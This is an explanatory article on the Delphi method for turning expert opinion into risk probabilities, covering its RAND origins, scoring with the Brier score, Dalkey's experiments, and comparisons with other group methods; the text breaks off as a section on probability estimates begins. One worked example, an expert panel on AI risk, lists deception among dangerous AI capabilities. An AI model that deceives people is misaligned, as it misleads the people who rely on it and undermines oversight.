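# The Delphi technique for estimating risk likelihoods: how it works, how accurate it is and where it fails

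## How a Delphi study produces a probability and how it is scored

The Delphi technique combines the opinions of a group of experts into one estimate. Organisers put the same questions to every member of a panel, collect the answers anonymously, show the panel a summary and invite everyone to revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organisers report the group's estimate, usually the mean or median of the final answers. Risk analysts use the technique when there are too few past cases to calculate a probability from. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, note that researchers often ask Delphi panels for the probability of an event within a certain period, or for its likely date.

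### Origin at RAND

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the technique in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, in a project funded by the US Air Force. They asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, and their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. Brown (1968) reports in *Delphi Process* that the experts answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals, after which the largest answer was about three times the smallest, down from a hundred times.

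Linstone and Turoff (1975) point out in *The Delphi Method* that calculating the answer would have required costly data collection and computer models almost too large for the machines of the time, and that guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would still have dominated the results. The work stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then published it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, where they described their aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

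RAND's researchers distrusted the obvious alternative, a committee. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, drew on two decades of psychological research to explain why. The person who talks most sways the group, but how much people talk has very little correlation with how much they know. Much of the talk serves the interests of the speakers or the group and doesn't help solve the problem; Dalkey called this noise. Members also shift their views towards the majority's, as the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure had shown. Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whom Brown quotes, also objected that people are unwilling to abandon an opinion once they have stated it in public.

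### One risk question from panel to final figure

In the autumn of 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked a panel about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One question was how likely AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons development or cyber-offence, were to cause a catastrophe within five years.

**Choosing the panel.** The organisers admitted people who had at least two years in a relevant job (at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, for instance) or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Neither criterion measures the accuracy of a person's past probability estimates. The organisers recruited through direct invitations, nominations from other participants, a public sign-up form and professional networks. In all, 272 people from 37 countries took part.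 Each estimated harm only for the risks they said they knew about, so each figure is based on estimates from between 34 and 163 people.

**Wording the event.** Panellists need a threshold and a deadline to estimate an event's probability. Here the threshold for catastrophe was, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms, and the deadline was September 2030. Panellists also had to assume a scenario. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are and take no additional measures against AI risks. The financial threshold was $10 billion in a pilot, but the organisers raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The level below catastrophe still stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level.

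Each panellist first spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who put 20 points on the top level estimated a 20% probability of catastrophic harm. Panellists could add a rationale, the written reason for an estimate.

A month later the organisers showed panellists histograms of the first answers, the rationales with names removed, and a digest of them. RAND's early studies used fewer statistics and more argument. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, describes feeding back the median and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers), then asking anyone far from the median to justify their estimate. The organisers circulated those justifications and collected counter-arguments. In Brown's example, panellists estimated the world population in the year 2000 over four rounds. They gave a number, then reasons (wider use of birth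 control on the low side, falling death rates on the high side), then criticisms of one another's reasons, then a final number. The person who prepares the summary, usually called the facilitator, has considerable influence. According to *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, the facilitator may direct the panel's attention to outlying forecasts and the reasons for them.

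Panellists could change their estimates in October and again in November. The survey form already contained their previous answers, which saved them work but also made it easiest to leave those answers unchanged. Of the 272 who began, 214 completed all three rounds.

*How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a scoping review, found that organisers stop after a preset number of rounds, when the panel agrees or when answers stop changing. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds and did not require the harm estimates to reach any level of agreement. A preset number of rounds is the most common rule, and over 70% of Delphi studies do not use consensus as their stopping criterion, according to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*. It also warns that panellists may grow frustrated and agree just to end the exercise. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods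 for genetic counselors* recommends choosing the rule before collecting data, so that researchers cannot make arbitrary decisions partway through. The case against waiting for agreement is even stronger for probabilities, because stopping once the answers are close together selects for closeness, and a panel can converge on a wrong number.

The organisers calculated the final figure by averaging the points that panellists had put on the top level. For dangerous capabilities under business as usual, the mean was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. Saeri and colleagues describe such values as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated real-world frequencies.

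### The four features and what each is for

RAND researcher Khodyakov (2023) lists four characteristics of the Delphi method: anonymity, iteration, feedback to participants and a statistical group answer. Dalkey listed three because he treated iteration and feedback as one.

Anonymity limits the influence of a dominant speaker. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) defines it as reporting opinions to the group without attributing them to specific individuals. The panel's membership need not be secret, and many panellists in the AI study co-authored the paper. Controlled feedback reduces noise because the organisers decide what passes between panellists and can leave out anything irrelevant to the question. Iteration lets panellists consider what they overlooked and change their minds without losing face, since their earlier answers were private.

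Averaging the panel's final estimates reduces pressure to conform, because panellists don't have to agree and dissenters' estimates count like everyone else's. A spread of opinion in the last round is a normal result. Some pressure remains, because panellists who see a histogram of the answers can tell where the majority stands. Dalkey listed social pressure among the factors "clearly at work" when answers narrowed between rounds.

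### Three uses that share a name

Some Delphi studies forecast events that will resolve, meaning that anyone can look up the outcome on a known date. In 1966 Robert Campbell, then a doctoral student, had seminar groups forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of that year, with some groups using Delphi. He could measure the error in every forecast once the official figures came out.

Other studies estimate a quantity that nobody can observe. The bomb study, the technique's founding application, was one of these, so no one has ever been able to check its answer. Linstone and Turoff also list gathering current and historical data that are "not accurately known" as an application, and those estimates can't be checked either unless a better record turns up.

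In the third use, a panel agrees on what people should do. *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Management of Non-chemotherapeutic Extravasation*, which concerns drugs that leak from a vein into the surrounding tissue, reports the percentage of panellists who answered yes to each item. The protocol *SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding clinical trials* automatically puts an item on a reporting checklist if at least 70% of respondents rate it 7 to 9, the band for "critically important". That 70% is a share of the panel rather than the probability of an event, so it cannot be scored against later outcomes.

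Mixing these up does harm because much of the published advice on running a Delphi study comes from medicine. Khodyakov and his team found about 20,000 articles that used or discussed the method, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals. Agreement is a sensible goal for a guideline, but it helps a forecast only if it makes the probability more accurate.

A forecast can be scored directly only if its question eventually gets a clear answer, and the AI question only partly meets that condition. It has a deadline and a numerical threshold for deaths and money. But the threshold also covers damage to democratic norms, and in 2030 two honest judges could disagree about whether that damage had reached the scale of a civilisation. They might also disagree about whether AI capabilities were the cause.

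### The methods Delphi competes with

The simplest alternative to Delphi is a statistical group, in which people make separate estimates without any contact and the organisers average them. The first round of every Delphi study is already a statistical group, so the later rounds are worthwhile only if they improve on it. This is harder than it sounds because, as Dalkey pointed out, averaging helps almost by definition. The median of a set of answers is at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and the error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the individuals.

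An interacting group is an ordinary committee whose members discuss the question freely and agree on an answer. The nominal group technique lies between a committee and a Delphi study. *Nominal Group Technique* (Dunham, 1998) describes a version for choosing among ideas, in which people write down ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them and then vote in private. For a numerical question, each person makes an estimate alone, discusses the question face to face with the group and then makes a second estimate alone. The organisers average the second estimates.

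In practice, the boundaries between Delphi and similar methods are loose. Panellists often want to know whom they are disagreeing with, and in the 1990s researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles created a "modified Delphi" with a discussion, usually in person, between two rounds of rating. Khodyakov concedes that this gives up anonymity. The modified version is close to a nominal group, so readers of a risk assessment that mentions Delphi may need to check whether the panellists met.

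### Calibration and the Brier score

A panel that gives an event a 20% probability is not wrong if the event happens. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, so judging a forecaster takes a batch of forecasts.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Among all the events to which a well-calibrated panel gives 20%, about a fifth occur. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, puts a number on the quality of a whole batch. For each event, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all *N* events:

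Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Because errors are squared, panellists get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A panellist who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

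Now take ten events, of which one happens, and three panels that each give the same probability to all ten.

| Stated probability | Event that happened | Nine that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80² = 0.6400 | 9 × 0.20² = 0.3600 | 0.1000 |
| 10% | 0.90² = 0.8100 | 9 × 0.10² = 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 5% | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 9 × 0.05² = 0.0225 | 0.0925 |

The 10% panel scores best, as it should, because one event in ten occurred, but the margin is small. The panel that said 5%, half the observed rate, is only 0.0025 behind. Even a panel that said 1% would score 0.0981, better than the panel that said 20%.

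The score measures distance in percentage points and ignores ratios. If half of all events happen, a panel that says 41% for each gets a penalty 0.0081 higher than one that says 50%. If a tenth of them happen, a panel that says 1% for each also gets a penalty 0.0081 higher than one that says 10%, although it has understated the risk tenfold. The second mistake is far worse for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster.

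A good score also requires more than calibration. The 10% panel matched the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen, but did not indicate which event to prepare for. A panel that said 55% for the event that happened and 5% for each of the others would have scored 0.0225.

When two panels' estimates differ as little as 5% and 10%, luck can easily decide which panel scores better. Suppose that each of the ten events has a 10% chance and that they are independent. There is then a 35% chance that none of them happens, in which case the panel that said 5% gets the better score, 0.0025 against 0.0100. The panel that said 10% would need roughly 400 resolved questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better, and there are not that many resolved questions about catastrophes.

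## How revising estimates between rounds changes the error

Catastrophes are too rare to check many risk estimates against, so researchers test whether a second round improves on the first by using questions whose answers they can look up. Dalkey's team at RAND ran an extensive series of these tests in the spring and summer of 1968. His report also explains why a second round should help, but the explanation depends on a condition that a panel on rare risks may not meet.

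### The RAND experiments of 1968

Dalkey paid university students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. He wanted students who did not know the answer but knew enough about the subject to make an informed estimate, roughly as an expert does when forecasting. The groups had between 11 and 30 members, and the standard task was 20 questions. After the first round, the experimenters gave each group the median and the upper and lower quartiles of its own answers and asked the same questions again. The students received no other information between rounds, so any improvement had to come from those figures and from what they already knew.

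Two students' first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The shape of the distribution suggested to Dalkey that people were thinking in ratios, so he measured a group's error by the ratio of its median to the true answer. On that scale, an estimate of half the true number is as wrong as an estimate of double it.

Across 220 questions, the median moved closer to the truth on 89, stayed the same on 80 and moved further away on 51. Of the 140 medians that changed, 64% improved. If improving and worsening were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. None of the eleven groups had more medians worsen than improve. The changes were small, however, and Dalkey thought the improvement "not particularly impressive" compared with the narrowing of the answers. One reason the improvement was small is that many of the first medians were already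 close to the truth. When a group's first answer was very accurate, revision made it worse on average.

The gain also varied with how the experimenters asked the question. In one experiment, 30 students gave low, middle and high estimates instead of a single number, and their median improved on ten questions and worsened on one. This was the largest gain in the series, but the experiment had no control group.

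Dalkey tested whether the students would have improved without feedback, simply by thinking again. He withheld feedback from two groups until the third round. One group waited 24 hours between the first two rounds and the other waited half an hour. A control group for the 24-hour experiment received feedback from the second round onwards. Each group answered 20 questions.

| Group | Second median compared with first | Third median compared with second |
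|---|---|---|
| Feedback from round two | 8 better, 7 same, 5 worse | 5 better, 11 same, 4 worse |
| No feedback until round three, 24-hour gap | 9 better, 2 same, 9 worse | 6 better, 8 same, 6 worse |
| No feedback until round three, half-hour gap | 4 better, 9 same, 7 worse | 9 better, 6 same, 5 worse |

Asking again without feedback did not improve the estimates in either group. Only the half-hour group improved once it had feedback, although Dalkey wrote that both groups did. The 24-hour group got feedback in the third round, and as many of its medians got worse as got better. The direct comparison, eight against five with feedback and nine against nine without, is far too small to show whether feedback helps.

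Better evidence on re-asking came much later, from *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), in which 92 undergraduates answered 16 factual questions twice, alone and with no new information. Their second answers were not significantly more accurate on any question. Extra thinking time did little for the RAND students either, whose errors were smallest with about 30 seconds per question and slightly larger with a minute or two.

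Rounds after the second seem to add little. In the control group above, the third round left 11 of 20 medians unchanged and improved only one more than it worsened. In another of Dalkey's experiments, which had four rounds, answers were most accurate in the second and became less accurate after that, though the written reasons included in the later rounds may have contributed. Dalkey had also reported from earlier RAND studies that the spread of answers narrows mainly between the first and second rounds.

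### Holdouts and swingers

For each question, Dalkey divided the group into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. Students were more likely to change their answer the further it was from the median, and the relationship was almost linear, at least over the range where most answers lay. The holdouts were therefore mostly people whose first answers were near the median. Those answers tended to be more accurate than the swingers' answers and those of the group as a whole.

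These two tendencies are enough to improve the group's mean, which always lies between the mean of the holdouts and the mean of the swingers. When the swingers move towards the group, the group's mean moves towards that of the holdouts. If the holdouts are closer to the truth, the group's mean improves.

Suppose five panellists estimate what percentage of storage tanks of a certain type will leak within ten years. Three keep their first estimates, and two move halfway to the group's mean.

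| Round | Holdouts | Swingers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 10, 12 | 30, 50 | 22 | 12 |
| Second | 8, 10, 12 | 26, 36 | 18.4 | 12 |

Revising reduces the mean's error from 12 percentage points to 8.4 if 10% of the tanks turn out to leak, but increases it from 18 points to 21.6 if 40% do. The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 42 points to 28 in both cases, so organisers who have only the answers can't tell whether revising has made the mean more or less accurate.

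More rounds don't help the panel tell how many tanks leak. If the swingers, who revise their estimates, again move halfway to the new mean, the third-round mean is 15.88%. However many tanks leak, with enough repetitions the mean settles at 10%, the average estimate of the three holdouts, who never change theirs.

The effect on the error then depends on why these panelists kept their estimates. Some people keep an answer because they have good grounds for it, and others because they are stubborn, in a hurry or, as may have happened in the AI survey, given a form with their old answer already filled in.

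The median in the example stays at 12% because a median changes only if somebody crosses it. Even if every panellist adopted the median, it would stay where it was. Yet the median changed on 140 of the 220 RAND questions, and it improved more often than it worsened. The explanation so far doesn't account for this. Some students must have crossed the median, and something must have made crossings towards the truth more common.

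Dalkey also saw evidence of more than convergence in the number of cases where the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts, which rose from 94 in the first round to 125 in the second. He argued that convergence alone could not produce this rise, because holdouts who start out more accurate than the group would remain so, but it can. If 15% of the tanks leak, the holdouts' mean is off by 5 points in both rounds, while convergence cuts the group's error from 7 points to 3.4. The changes in the median are better evidence that more than convergence was involved.

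To account for what was left over, Dalkey compared how far students moved their estimates with how far those estimates had been from the median and from the true answer. He used an analogy from physics to describe the result as two forces. The pull of the median was much stronger, but among students whose estimates were equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more, as though the true answer also exerted a weak pull.

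The students didn't know the true answer. To explain this second pull, Dalkey supposed that some information remained unused after the first round and that feedback somehow led the group to use it, but he admitted that his data could not show how. Differences in confidence may explain it: if people who know little also feel unsure, they will change their estimates more readily, and the group's estimates will move towards those of people who know more. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, attribute the proposal that accuracy and confidence go together to Dalkey's 1975 account of opinion change.

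Panellists can be drawn towards the group's view even when the summary of that view is false. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975), Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe a panel that rated the importance of nine goals for a transport project. The organisers chose a goal on which the panel seemed to agree, keeping construction and operating costs down, and secretly altered the histogram of its first-round scores to shift the mean. The false histogram affected the next round's scores, although no written arguments came with it. The panel was rating priorities, so its scores could not be right or wrong, but nothing suggests that people who estimate probabilities are any better at detecting a misleading summary.

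### Why an error that everyone shares survives

In another chapter of *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, Dalkey set out a "theory of errors" that treats a panel's answers like repeated readings from an imperfect instrument. The middle of the readings is the best estimate, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is. This approach, which he said was most popular in the Soviet Union, fitted his data on numerical estimates better than any other. But he acknowledged that nobody had a theory to explain why experts are as accurate as they are, or why they behaved like "biased instruments".

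The approach could still rely on the built-in advantage of averaging, which takes an exact form for the mean and squared errors:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. To derive the identity, split each person's error into two parts, the distance from that person's answer to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth. Then square the sum and average over the panel. The cross term disappears because distances from a mean add up to zero. The five panellists' answers give these figures:

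| Tanks that leak | Round | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | First | 401.6 | 257.6 | 144 (12²) |
| 10% | Second | 188 | 117.44 | 70.56 (8.4²) |
| 40% | First | 581.6 | 257.6 | 324 (18²) |
| 40% | Second | 584 | 117.44 | 466.56 (21.6²) |

Convergence between rounds can make the mean estimate less accurate. The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance, so less is subtracted when the variance shrinks. In this example the variance falls by 140.16 whatever the true leak rate is, and the mean improves only if the average individual squared error falls by more than that. If 10% of the tanks leak, that average falls by 213.6 and the mean improves. If 40% leak, it rises slightly, so the squared error of the mean rises by slightly more than 140.16.

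Individual estimates can also improve a great deal while the panel's answer stays as wrong as before. Suppose all five panellists adopt the first-round mean of 22%, and 10% of the tanks leak. The average squared individual error drops from 401.6 to 144 and the variance drops to zero, but the mean is still 12 points too high.

The identity doesn't separate errors that differ between panellists from errors that they have in common. Yaniv (2012) treats an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, and points out that averaging reduces the random part. Write *T* for the truth, *b* for a bias that all panellists share and *e* for a panellist's own random error, so that the panellist's first answer is *T* + *b* + *e*. The group's mean is then *T* + *b* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average of the random errors. A panellist who keeps a fraction *w* of the old answer and takes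 the rest from the mean arrives at:

*w*(*T* + *b* + *e*) + (1 − *w*)(*T* + *b* + *ē*) = *T* + *b* + *we* + (1 − *w*)*ē*

Revision has blended the random errors but left *b* unchanged, and further rounds won't change it either, whatever the value of *w*. If all five panellists had relied on a handbook that overstated the likelihood of leaks by five percentage points, their first-round answers would have been 13, 15, 17, 35 and 55. The mean would have fallen from 27% to 23.4%, five points above the original figure in each round. The gaps between the answers would have been the same as in the original example, so the histogram would not have revealed the error.

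Experts are quite likely to share errors of this kind. Cooke (2025) notes in *Wisdom or Madness* that scientists on a forecasting panel have similar training, follow the same literature and often know one another. New evidence could correct a shared error. So could a panellist whose different background kept them from making it, if the others listen. Wright and Rowe accordingly conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that a change of opinion after group deliberation is most likely to be appropriate in a diverse group that protects minority opinion.

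### What the spread of answers reveals about the error

Dalkey tested whether agreement among panel members indicates accuracy. For each question, he compared the standard deviation of the first-round answers with the error of the group's median. The correlation was 0.26, which he called "not high enough to be interesting", and the spread accounted for only about 7% of the variation in error between questions. When he averaged the errors of questions with a similar spread, however, the average error rose linearly with the standard deviation. A wide first-round spread therefore suggests that a batch of questions will have larger errors on average, but it is a poor guide to the error on any single question.

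The RAND groups' errors were also around three times as large as Dalkey expected from chance alone. If 14 people make independent errors centred on the truth, their mean will typically miss by about a quarter of the standard deviation of their estimates. Dalkey attributed most of the excess to bias but also offered another explanation. The distribution he got by combining ranges given by students was on average three times as wide as the spread of single estimates. When people have to name one number, their answers may lie much closer together than their uncertainty justifies, so a histogram of best guesses may make a panel look more certain than its members are.

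After feedback, both the spread and the error shrank, but the spread shrank more, so a given standard deviation went with a larger error in the second round than in the first. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". The leaking tanks example shows the effect on a small scale, even in the favourable case where 10% leak. The standard deviation falls by 32%, from 16.0 points to 10.8, and the mean's error by 30%. When 40% leak, the error goes from 1.1 standard deviations to 2.0.

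Agreement in the last round is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same amount of agreement in the first. People who agree in the first round have reached similar answers separately, but by the last round some agree because they have seen the histogram. If a report gives only the final spread, readers can't tell how much of the agreement was there from the start.

Agreement is a limited sign of quality even when experts answer separately. Cooke analysed 40 panels, whose 698 experts had estimated 586 quantities with answers that researchers knew or later learned, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Panels whose experts tended to err on the same side of the truth had less well-calibrated experts, yet the average of their forecasts tended to have a smaller percentage error. Cooke also checked whether the experts' 90% ranges contained the true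 value. On panels that were accurate as a whole, the experts who resembled their colleagues in this respect were more accurate, while on inaccurate panels the experts who differed were more accurate. These findings are compatible with Dalkey's, because Dalkey compared questions, whereas Cooke compared panels and the experts on them. Agreement may help to identify the easier questions even if it doesn't show which panel to trust.

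### Later experiments on social influence

Research on the "wisdom of crowds" in the 2010s was less encouraging. In 2011 Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, over five rounds. Participants saw a summary statistic of their group's answers on some questions, every answer on others, and nothing new on the rest. According to Gürçay and colleagues, the groups that received feedback were no more accurate than the combined answers of people who worked alone.

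This surprised Gürçay and colleagues, who suspected that statistics alone helped too little or that participants had too little incentive to work together. In their experiment, groups of eight to ten students saw one another's estimates and confidence ratings, then had 90 seconds to discuss each question by online chat. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the experimenters paid them for individual or group accuracy. The spread of estimates narrowed on more than 80% of the questions. Dalkey, by contrast, had found that face-to-face discussion tended to make group estimates worse.

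These scores measure the accuracy of individuals, so they conflict with the 2011 experiment less than they seem to. The students could have achieved much of the gain by moving their estimates towards the middle, which need not improve the group's combined answer.

The formula that Gürçay and colleagues propose for revision makes this plain. They ask how many people in a group of *n* a participant expects to do worse, and call the number *c*:

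second estimate = (*c*/*n*) × own first estimate + ((*n* − *c*)/*n*) × group median

In a group of ten with a median of 12%, someone who said 50% and expects five of the others to do worse would move to 31%. Under this formula, confident people stay near their first estimates (holdouts), while unsure people move further towards the median (swingers). But nobody crosses the median, so in a group with an odd number of members the median cannot change. The formula therefore explains why answers converge and individuals improve, but not why 89 medians improved at RAND. The group's mean can still move, and whether it moves closer to the truth depends on whether the confident people are also the accurate ones.

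Evidence on whether revising estimates reduces error is mixed. Bolger and colleagues recruited 252 people online to answer ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, including whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After answering, each participant saw between 6 and 18 answers from earlier respondents, with reasons, and could then revise. The experimenters always arranged the answers so that two-thirds contradicted the participant, but participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, and on one question harmful changes far outnumbered helpful ones. People with low confidence were no more likely than others to change their answers, although an earlier study of Australian rules football forecasts had supported the idea that they would be.

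The design probably made benefits harder to find. On eight of the ten questions, most participants were right at the start, so the contrary majority they were shown was usually wrong. In an ordinary Delphi study, the summary for those eight questions would have favoured the correct answer. The experiment shows that people mostly ignored a majority that carried no information about the truth. Their reluctance to change helped them keep correct answers here, but it would have limited their improvement if the majority had been right.

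Other researchers have found people more willing to follow the group. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that pressures towards consensus remain in Delphi despite its safeguards, and that a panellist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment with a multiple-choice variant of Delphi in which group members saw only a summary of one another's answers. Social influence was substantial even though participants had an incentive to admit ignorance, and the outcome was poor on tricky questions. If the most popular first answer is wrong, a summary draws everyone's attention to it.

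Dalkey had foreseen something like this in his chapter for *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*. Test designers know that some questions are so hard that a typical person does worse than chance. Dalkey had no good data on whether experts face such questions in practice, but he thought that the questions of most interest in applied work were, almost by definition, difficult.

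## How accurate Delphi has been against averages, discussion and other methods

Researchers have compared Delphi with other methods since the 1960s, mostly in small experiments with students. Delphi has beaten meetings and plain averages more often than it has lost to them, usually by small margins. Its record is weakest in experiments where people estimated probabilities, the task closest to risk assessment.

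### Counting wins and losses

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments and counted how often Delphi came out ahead.

| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Interacting groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

They found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures, such as the nominal group technique.

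If Delphi made no difference and every study with a winner were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. Delphi's 5 to 1 record against meetings is therefore much weaker evidence of an advantage. The evidence weakened further when Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical tasks. That left three wins, one loss and two ties, and a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would occur by chance more than 60% of the time. According to Graefe and Armstrong, Woudenberg's 1991 review also found Delphi only slightly more accurate than unstructured discussion.

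A tally also doesn't show how large each win was. Even the small gain from the second round at RAND would count as a win for Delphi over the statistical group. A tally also gives an experiment with four questions the same weight as one with 300.

The studies are also not fully independent, because experimenters reused one another's material. Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, adapted two of their four problems from a 1973 experiment by Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster and took the other two from an almanac, the kind of source that RAND had used. If Delphi happens to work especially well on almanac questions, that will improve its results in every study that uses them.

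Unpublished results could distort the comparison with statistical groups especially. The first round of any Delphi study provides the figures for this comparison, but a researcher whose later rounds did not improve accuracy has little reason to publish them. The published studies have gaps too. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999) reports that there were few validation studies and that these often omitted the relevant conditions, which makes it difficult to work out which parts of the procedure affect accuracy.

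### Questionnaires against meetings

The RAND experiments of 1968 included two comparisons of Delphi with face-to-face discussion. In one, Dalkey divided ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer into two groups of five. Each group answered ten almanac questions through four rounds of questionnaires, completed in separate cubicles, and ten through discussion. The order of the sessions alternated so that neither method gained from practice.

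The discussions were more structured than most committee meetings. Each group picked a leader at random, listed everything relevant it knew, worked out several ways to reach an answer, judged how sound each was and then tried to agree. The groups reached agreement on 19 of the 20 questions.

The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion on 7. Dalkey acknowledged that this result was not statistically significant by itself, although a test based on ranks favoured the questionnaire. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 occurs by chance about a quarter of the time.

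In the other experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in threes (and one pair) and gave final individual answers. Dalkey had warned them to guard against the known hazards of discussion. Feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, while discussion improved nine and worsened eight. Dalkey inferred that the group would have done better to stop before the discussion.

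However, the discussion always came last, after the feedback had produced its gains. Another round of feedback might have achieved no more. The RAND control group that received figures instead of a discussion at that stage had the same net gain of one median.

Delphi's most lopsided win was in Campbell's study of economic forecasts. After four rounds, the Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 of the 16 series and the other groups' forecasts on 2. If the series were independent, a result this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But they all described the same economy in the same quarter. If growth was faster than most people expected, the more optimistic groups would have been more accurate on many of the series, whatever their method. The method Delphi was compared with is also hard to define, because Campbell let the other groups talk freely and forecast however they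 liked.

Campbell then had each group meet to discuss four or five of the series. In seven cases out of nine, discussion made the forecasts of the two Delphi groups worse, but it improved the other groups' forecasts in six out of nine. Dalkey took the Delphi groups' results as a sign that discussion does harm. Those results may also reflect how accurate the forecasts were before discussion, since accurate forecasts have more room to get worse. At RAND, the most accurate first-round medians also got worse when participants revised their estimates without any discussion.

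Dalkey's more cautious conclusion was that discussion has no advantage over averaging people's answers. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that discussion makes estimates worse.

### Four methods on the same questions

Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) called traditional meetings "inefficient and ineffective" for forecasting and compared two alternatives, Delphi and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on the answer, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Armstrong and Graefe then compared meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets in a laboratory.

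In the study, 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania were assigned to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Most groups had four to six members. All answered the same ten factual questions, such as what share of the US population was 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. The answers were percentages but not probabilities.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
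| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Meeting | 7.21 |

Delphi's error was 22% smaller than that of the meetings, but the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two individual questions and significantly less accurate on none. Markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three. Before the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong asked eight specialists how the methods would rank, and none expected meetings to beat any of the others.

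Delphi was also the only method that significantly improved on the average of the members' earlier, separate estimates. The experimenters used the mean for the separate estimates but the median for the final Delphi answers, which may have helped Delphi because a median is less sensitive to one wild guess. This switch cannot be the whole explanation, because they also made it for nominal groups, whose gain was not significant. The Delphi software also required a lower and an upper bound with every estimate, which may have helped too. At RAND, the group that gave low, middle and high estimates had improved more than any other.

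Graefe and Armstrong suggest that the methods differed so little because the students all drew on the same general knowledge. They expect structured methods to help more when each member knows something different. When a company is choosing a site for a shop, for instance, one person may know the cost of labour and another the traffic. The laboratory setting also favoured meetings, because no participant's boss was present.

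The students' impressions were a poor guide to accuracy. They found meetings cooperative but had the least confidence in the answers meetings produced. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement and the most confidence.

### When the answers are probabilities

Five experiments had groups estimate probabilities or likelihoods, and Delphi came first in none of them.

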